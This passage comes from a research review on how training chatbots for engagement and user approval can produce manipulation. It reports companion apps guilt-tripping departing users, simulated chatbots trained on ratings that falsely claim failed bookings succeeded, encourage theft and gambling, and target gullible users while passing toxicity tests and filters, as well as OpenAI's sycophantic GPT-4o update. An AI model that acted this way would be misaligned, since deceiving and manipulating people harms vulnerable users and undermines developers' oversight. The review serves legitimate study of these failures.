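| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%, while Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative responses. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In real conversations on Flourish and two other chatbots, people said goodbye only 12% to 23% of the time, so in most sessions a companion would have no goodbye to respond to. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations.

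The researchers then tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion replied with one of six scripted responses. People who got a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics increased both figures by less. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra engagement, and enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative response, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

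The most effective tactic, promising one more thing, also seemed the least likely to drive users away. In a further experiment, people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 43 after the promise, 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion begged the user to stay, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm in the role-play. If people behave as they say they would, a company that watched its retention figures would have a reason to remove the begging but not the promise.

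*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examined longer relationships through interviews with 16 young adults who had dated an AI companion, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Participants described companions that followed almost every message with another question, asked for reassurance and became jealous. One companion threatened suicide when the user tried to end the relationship. Another started arguments and then blocked the user, who used up the day's free messages trying to make up and was then asked to pay. The sample was small, and the researchers found several participants through their public posts, so the study can show that these things happen but not how often.

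### Did training cause these tactics?

Neither study shows that training caused the behaviour. Chen and Hiniker attribute it to design but did not examine how any company built its chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour results from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

Training on engagement could plausibly teach a chatbot to delay a user's exit. Chai's simplest labelling rule always counted the last reply before a user left as unengaging. A polite goodbye is usually the last reply, so the reward model would learn to score it lower than a reply that delayed the exit. Meta's prediction of whether the user would continue has the same bias, but its thumbs-up model has the opposite bias, because people often give a friendly ending a thumbs-up.

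The audit gives this explanation little support, though. Chai is the only one of the six apps with a published account of training on users' replies, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five that used it. Chai may have changed its system between 2023 and the audit, and the other companies may have trained on similar signals without saying so.

The characters could also be responsible. Language models learn from fiction, in which lovers often beg each other to stay. A user created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a character in a book who had a mental illness. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit used popular characters that the apps displayed. If clingy characters hold people's attention, they could become popular and reach more users without anyone training the underlying model to be clingy.

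To separate these causes, researchers need to compare the same chatbot with different rewards. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* using BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, but they did not study farewells. They trained several reward models on 3.1 million of its logged replies, each to predict a different user reaction. The chatbot drafted 20 replies at a time, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. A language model then classified the selected replies.

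| How the reply was chosen | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asked for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot reply | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of 20 drafts | 16% | 7% | 43% |
| Most likely to get any answer | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer of five words or more | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Choosing replies that would get any answer made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, while choosing replies that would get a joyful answer had the opposite effect. Pang and colleagues suggest that rewarding any answer favoured provocation, since annoyed users may also write back. Most of the increase in the chatbot's questions appeared even when the selection ignored users' reactions, so a companion that keeps asking questions may not have learned to do so from engagement.

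The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that each row is based on about 200 replies, so chance could account for differences of a few points. The comparison is still the most direct evidence that a reward for keeping people talking can make a chatbot more hostile. It does not show whether hostility keeps people talking, because paid raters judged the new replies and the team never tested them on BlenderBot's users.

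## Chatbots trained on users' approval, in simulation and at OpenAI

Meta kept users' thumbs-up ratings out of its reinforcement learning because a chatbot could raise its score through flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers do train on such ratings. Companies have reason to do so because users supply the ratings for free and satisfied users are good for business. The researchers used simulated users so they could reward a chatbot for harmful advice without exposing real people to it.

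### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for the conversations. In most settings, a separate copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulated user gave to each. For example, if it gave 70% to an 8 and 30% to a 6, the reply scored 7.4.

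Meta's annotators compared pairs of replies, but a thumbs-up applies to a single reply. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model on such unpaired labels. It uses replies labelled good or bad, each with the conversation that preceded it, and adjusts the model to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely.

Williams and colleagues ran KTO in rounds until ratings stopped rising. In each round, the current chatbot held a new batch of conversations. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the chatbot on these examples before the next round. Most runs sampled 160 conversations per environment, which gives about ten examples with each label.

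The table shows the four settings. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | Opening situations | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | A harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 12,800 | A request for a booking, which always fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | 25,600 | Doubts about whether to try something risky | To make the user more likely to try it |
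| Political questions | 12,800 | A question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit is thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever, describes the theft as a loan and suggests how to avoid getting caught.

In the booking setting, users could not see the booking tool's error message, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if there had been no error, or to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

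In the action-advice setting, the chatbot learned to leave out the disadvantages of whatever the user was considering. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot raised its ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

The chatbot's behaviour in the therapy and political settings resembles preference discovery, because the users already wanted agreement and the chatbot learned to supply it. Talking someone into gambling or out of a trip is closer to preference shaping. The researchers call all of it "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values.

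### Harmful replies within a few rounds

At the start, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some action-advice conversations, and the replies that would earn the highest ratings often conflicted with its safety training. The method had no exploration bonus or reserved places for unusual replies, so the chatbot tried new behaviour only through random sampling, the ordinary randomness in how a language model chooses its words. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO may be good at detecting which small changes to a harmless reply raise its rating.

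Small changes could add up to a large one over repeated rounds of training. Suppose replies differ only in how encouraging they are, following a bell curve, and users always prefer more encouragement. The most encouraging sixteenth of replies then average about two standard deviations above the mean. If each round moves the mean to that level and the spread stays the same, then after three rounds the typical reply is so encouraging that the original chatbot would have matched it about once in 550 million attempts. Each round relies only on replies that the current chatbot writes about one time in sixteen. Real training is less efficient, because ratings also depend on the user and the topic, and the variety of replies may shrink.

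Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler training method that used only the best conversations led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

In exploratory runs that optimised over up to ten turns of conversation, the researchers found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. But training was unstable in these runs, so they are poor evidence that optimising over long conversations is safe. Longer conversations might make manipulation worse, since a chatbot could change a user early on and be rewarded for it later.

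### Picking out susceptible users

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Many real people would prefer an uncomfortable truth, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their habits, while the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

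Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. When the researchers showed it two profiles that differed only in character traits, it gave harmful advice to the gullible user and sensible advice to the independent one.

Suppose that encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating from 5 to 9 but lowers anyone else's from 8 to 2. With 2% of users susceptible, the average ratings would be:

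- 7.94 if the chatbot encourages nobody
- 2.14 if it encourages everybody
- 8.02 if it encourages only the susceptible users

Targeting raises the average by only 0.08 points, which a company might not notice. The training method could be more sensitive to the difference, because it learned only from the best and worst conversations. About three of every 160 conversations would be with susceptible users, and in this example all three would enter the training data. Those in which the chatbot encouraged the user would score 9 and be among the best, while the others would score 5 and be among the worst. Susceptible users would then supply about 15% of the training examples despite being 2% of the population.

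The researchers also tested which cues the chatbot needed, using a population in which half the users were susceptible. When users' profiles differed only in favourite colour, the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it learned to target gullible people, perhaps because the word "gullible" made a safety-trained model more careful.

When the researchers removed the profile and left only faint hints in the user's message, the chatbot had trouble distinguishing the groups in a single turn but could do so in two. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could identify susceptible users only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. The chatbot had learned to use the conversation to infer something missing from its record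 of the user, much as Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender tested its users before provoking them.

### Safeguards and tests that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best. With filtering, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to detect, because users will eventually discover that a flight was never booked but may never suspect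 anything if they were persuaded not to travel.

The filter failed in the booking and action-advice settings because it missed many of the subtler problems. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests also missed much of the change. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on published tests of toxicity and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ at all, as expected if the tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the therapy conversations, so it could give developers false confidence.

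A language model could recognise the more blatant replies when it examined conversations like those used in training. Only the developer is likely to have such conversations, so an outside auditor would find it difficult to run this check.

The researchers also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. Asking it to think first did not make it behave better, though such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

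### The objection that the users were simulated

The main objection is that no real person gave any of this feedback. As in the simulations of recommenders, the researchers decided what their users would reward, and most of the feedback came from a copy of Llama, the model the chatbot had started from. Some of the chatbot's tactics might work better on Llama than on people.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument does not require typical users to behave like the simulated ones. If a small minority of users reward harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise those users, it can learn to target them. They also give reasons to expect flawed feedback from real people: many enjoy having their views confirmed, most rate advice before they know how it turned out, and users cannot see everything a chatbot does, as in the booking example.

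This is a good reply to the claim that the results are irrelevant, but it does not establish how often targeting would occur. That would depend on how many susceptible people leave ratings, how much harmless feedback is mixed with theirs and which other rewards the company uses. The researchers did not run the experiment on real users because it would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point instead to a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

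They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on Replika and Chai, two of the few platforms known to train on users' reactions. This is at most weak evidence that the training contributed, since companion apps attract people looking for emotional support however the chatbots are trained.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

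Six months after the paper appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings. This version was an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

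OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as whether a reply is correct, safe and likely to please. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable replies.

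The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

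The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and which of two replies people prefer. If users tend to like flattery, a chatbot trained on their approval will also do well in a test of their approval. Meta had a similar problem with version 12 of its chatbot, which its reward model preferred, but Meta's A/B test measured something different and revealed the fault.

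OpenAI responded to the model's behaviour on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second account, it added that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good.

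The episode partly answers the objection about simulated users. Real people's approval did favour a more sycophantic chatbot, enough for it to pass a large company's checks. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the same update without the ratings, so we cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. There is also no evidence that the model had learned to target susceptible users. The sycophancy was noticeable in ordinary use, and OpenAI recognised the problem within days. A fault that affected only 2% of users could take much longer to find.

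### Do people prefer flattering answers?

Later experiments have measured directly whether people approve of sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest to a less sycophantic one. People rated the sycophantic version's replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again, but it left them less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they had been right. A second experiment, with written scenarios, gave similar results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a longer version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

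In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots and chose one to continue with. One chatbot was sycophantic, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

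More flattery does not always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which differed in their instructions. The version told to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions. But the two versions told to be more sycophantic did no better than the ordinary model on satisfaction, respect or trust.

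The extra sycophancy made the model much less accurate in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. The accuracy-first version's low ratings may partly reflect a colder tone, since the instructions changed both how it spoke and how readily it agreed.

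Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that making a chatbot more sycophantic can reduce users' approval of it. They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Some people consulted an ordinary chatbot, some a more sycophantic one and some none. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker. It was much more sycophantic than the average of 102 other models. The researchers suggest that existing models may already be close to what users like best.

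The same experiment suggests that sycophantic advice does not always push people further in the direction they already favour. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial inclination than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. The researchers attribute this mainly to the information in the replies. The more sycophantic version weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

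The four studies are easier to reconcile if approval rises with sycophancy up to roughly the level of current chatbots, then levels off or falls. The first two mostly compared that level with something more neutral, while the last two also tested something more extreme. If this is right, training a neutral chatbot on the average user's approval would make it more sycophantic, but only up to about that level. The average matters less if the chatbot can tell users apart, because nearly half of the people in the choice experiment preferred a chatbot that was not sycophantic, and one that learned who they were could please both groups.

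Approval can also differ from engagement. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people exchanged about as many messages with the accuracy-first chatbot as with the others, even though they liked it less. Training on thumbs-up ratings might therefore produce a different chatbot than training on conversation length.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of the three kinds of chatbot every other day or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to turn to it for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people.

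This could be a small case of preference shaping, in which people came to expect from their friends the easy understanding they got from a chatbot. But where they wanted to seek advice shifted early and then stayed about the same, which would also fit people quickly discovering that they liked the chatbot. Asking the same questions some months after everyone had stopped using the chatbot would help to distinguish the two explanations.

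In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply was manipulative. Participants readily spotted tactics such as false claims of authority, but often missed flattery or took it for normal politeness. Some recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining. If that is common, a company cannot rely on user ratings to detect manipulation.

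### Current tests of manipulation

Other research measures what recent models do when a developer gives them a reason to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read one-sided information cards, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for a particular choice. In one condition, the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt.

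In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the secret goal and an instruction not to deceive. Talking to the model usually changed people's views more than the cards did in the policy and investment experiments, but less consistently in the health experiments. The additional manipulation often made no significant difference.

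People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone. Still, they suggest that counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to predict influence. A chatbot rewarded for success could drop the conspicuous tactics that don't work and keep those that do, so a lower count would not necessarily mean it had become less manipulative.

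In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as a user seeking comfort or choosing a product. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 kinds of manipulation. The researchers then tested how DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 responded to added instructions either to be objective and respect the user's independence, or to pursue a goal such as steering the user towards an option, keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent.

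With the second kind of instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36, and the simulated users resisted less. With the instruction to respect independence, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction had much effect on how far users resisted GPT-5.4. Yue and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training but did not test that explanation.

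The paper combines the results for all the goals, so we cannot tell how much of DeepSeek's change came from the pressure to prolong conversations. DeepSeek fabricated less information under both instructions, so the goals did not make every kind of manipulation more common.

These tests changed the models' instructions but not their training, so they provide only limited evidence about engagement-optimised chatbots. GPT-5.4 may ignore an instruction to make users dependent but still learn to do so from thousands of rewarded conversations. The Llama model in the 2024 simulations also behaved well in most settings before training began. A more direct test would train a current model for several rounds on the approval of a varied population, then check how it treats the few users whose feedback rewards harmful replies.

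## Whether reinforcement learning finds conversational strategies the base model lacks

The simulated chatbot that learned to encourage gambling first produced its tactics by chance during sampling, and training then made them common. It is unclear whether training can also produce tactics that the base model would never have used. Researchers disagree about this, and have mostly studied it in mathematics, where a program can check answers.

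### Why a model learns only from its own attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a problem. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A popular version called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

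Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. A recommender has a similar gap when its log has no record of a video being shown.

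Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how often a model must already produce a behaviour for reinforcement learning to teach it. They rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models also differ in size, so the team then changed the starting probability directly. Models first trained to produce the quotation learned quickly, while models trained to avoid it failed completely.

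A model that starts at 0.5% produces the quotation about once in 200 attempts, so a run with more attempts might have succeeded. The failures also depended on an all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues report that a graded reward, which rises as a reply needs fewer edits to match the quotation, can teach behaviour that was almost absent at the start.

### One try or 256

Researchers usually measure what a model can do at all with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

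1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 15.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training changes the two probabilities to 80% and 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 40%, but pass@256 falls to 56% because the model now rarely solves the second problem, even in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B after 450 steps of GRPO.

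| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Unseen, from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Unseen, from another collection (MATH500) | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

A base model given many tries solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. Researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems that a base model had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24.

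Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's existing tendencies both help and limit training. These tendencies make sensible answers likely enough to earn rewards, but most answers very unlike the model's usual output are nonsense, so training discourages them. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did extend what it could solve.

Later studies support this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens (words or parts of words) of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to the trained version's.

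Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. Much of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit. On one set of problems with a tight limit, the trained models scored 68% and their starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with a much higher limit. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to any trained model's score, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that seemed solvable only after training, about five held up when Yang took more samples or read the solutions.

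### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

A net change in the number of problems a model solves can hide gains behind losses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked 976 problems not used in training. The base model failed 265 of them in all 256 tries. After two passes through the training data, the model could solve 70 of these, but after 20 passes it could solve only 38. By then it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

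The losses are better established than the gains. A model that solves a problem once in 256 tries on average will fail all 256 tries about 37% of the time, so some "unsolvable" problems will appear to become solvable by luck. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rested on a single correct answer and only three on five or more, the number at which the researchers' test makes luck unlikely. The base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

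Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, explain how such losses arise. The model samples common correct answers most often, so these receive most of the rewards and become even more likely, while rarer correct answers become less likely. Chen and colleagues tried training only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong, with a penalty for each wrong answer. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Penalising sampled answers shifts probability to other answers, including some the model has never sampled, so it can learn a little even when every answer is wrong. But the model could already solve many of these problems some of the time. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers will still be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

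New abilities might also come from combining old ones. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single steps in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on tasks of two to five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it completes them about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Of the tasks that the base models had failed in all 128 tries, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

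Both sides can cite this result, because the base model in the example would have completed the five steps about once in 400 tries, so the sequence was not strictly new, but users would have experienced the change as a new ability. A chatbot could develop a conversational strategy in a similar way if it earned separate rewards for learning what worries a user, remembering it and bringing it up when the user is about to leave.

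Cai and colleagues further expanded the range of problems that models could solve by choosing problems near the limit of each model's ability. Across five models, 226 of the 538 cases that a base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary training. However, the models were first trained on a teacher's solutions to a small number of hard problems, so reinforcement learning does not account for all of the improvement. Meta's chatbots similarly learned from annotators' rewrites and a larger model's drafts.

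Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. By late 2026, much stronger AI systems had produced proofs that settled long-open problems in mathematics. Such a proof cannot be a copy of one in the training data, but the ability to produce it could have come from reinforcement learning, the base model or a search through many attempts. A laboratory could find out by giving the base model the same tools and number of attempts.

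### Rare tactics in millions of conversations

The same conversational tactic can work on many people. Hinting that there is something left to say, for instance, can delay almost any goodbye. Pass@k counts attempts at a single problem, so a chatbot with many users has far more chances to discover a tactic than 256 samples would give it. The table assumes one suitable reply per conversation.

| How often the model uses the tactic | Chance of seeing it in 256 replies | Expected uses in 10 million conversations |
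|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.00003% | 0.01 |

A researcher who read 256 replies would probably miss a tactic that the model uses once in 10,000 replies, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Training runs sample more than that. Chen and colleagues' model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems at each of 140 steps, or over a million answers. A tactic that rare would appear in them about 115 times.

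The tactic must also have a large enough effect to be detected. Suppose 80% of users normally answer a reply and the tactic raises this to 90%. In 1,000 uses, the company would see about 900 answers instead of 800, far outside the usual chance variation of about 13. If the tactic raised the rate only to 81%, the ten extra answers would be within that variation. The company would then need about 12,500 uses, or 125 million conversations, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Even a large effect would go unnoticed if the reward model did not treat those replies as similar.

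Instructions can make a rare reply much easier to find. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, note that a model needs an average of 1/p attempts to produce a reply of probability p. When training a model on mathematics problems, they added short hints, such as the name of a theorem, without giving the solution. Training with eight hinted answers per problem led to an average score of 48.9%, compared with 48.7% for 32 unhinted answers and 45.1% for 64.

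Characters on companion apps may work as such hints, although nobody designed them for that purpose. A chatbot playing a jealous lover is much more likely to beg a user to stay than one playing a tutor. If begging earns rewards, training could make it more common in other characters. Lee and colleagues deliberately trained for such a transfer by also teaching the model to give its successful hinted answers when it had no hint.

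The dispute over mathematics matters less to users than it may seem. If training raised a tactic's frequency from one reply in 10,000 to one in two, this would count under a strict test as only amplifying something the base model could already do. But users would now routinely meet a tactic they would almost never have met before. With best-of-four selection and a reward model that always favoured the tactic, this would take about seven rounds of retraining, if each retrained model perfectly matched the mix of selected replies.

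### Asking questions to find out who the user is

A chatbot can also explore more directly, by asking or testing something to learn about the user. Suppose half of users want jokes and half want advice. If the chatbot guesses right, the user sends ten more messages, and if it guesses wrong, the user sends two, so guessing leads to six messages on average. If asking first reveals what the user wants but reduces the total by one message, it leads to nine. A chatbot rewarded for the length of whole conversations could learn to ask because the answer helps it prolong the conversation. One rewarded only for getting the next message would ask only if questions tended to get answers.

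Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a chatbot to explore in this way. It taught simulated students, some of whom preferred hands-on activities while others preferred to learn by listening, for example to stories. After each turn, another language model estimated how likely each preference was. The chatbot earned a curiosity reward for the improvement in that estimate:

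reward = probability of the true preference after the turn − probability before it

This chatbot learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. The chatbot without the reward did little to find out the preference and learned it mainly when students happened to mention it. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the curious chatbot better at personalisation in 75% of comparisons, but better in overall conversation quality in only 40%. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 57.5% of comparisons on quality and 74% on personalisation.

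In theory, a curiosity reward of this kind does not change which policy is best. It gives the chatbot earlier feedback, which makes a good policy easier to find. A chatbot trained for long enough on a reward that depended on each user's preferences should therefore learn to ask questions without the curiosity reward, if asking leads to a higher reward by the end of the conversation.

Two other versions of the reward had side effects. One rewarded the chatbot at every turn for how accurate the estimate was, instead of how much it had improved. Suppose the probability of the true preference rises from 50% to 80% in the first turn, then to 90% in the second, and stays there. Rewarding improvement gives 0.3, then 0.1, then nothing. Rewarding accuracy above the 50% starting point gives 0.3, then 0.4 in every later turn, so the total after ten turns is 3.9 instead of 0.4. As expected from these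 totals, the chatbot learned to prolong conversations, although it was not directly rewarded for length.

The other version of the curiosity reward rewarded the chatbot for being certain about a student's type, whether or not it was correct. The chatbot trained this way tended to push students towards one type. In one conversation, it kept insisting on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour. They note that the chatbot trained without any curiosity reward showed it too, because its main reward ignored students' preferences.

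A company would struggle to avoid both problems, because it does not know its users' true preferences. It could reward a chatbot for becoming more certain about users or for predicting their reactions. The chatbot could earn either reward by making users more predictable, which is the incentive Russell described for recommenders.

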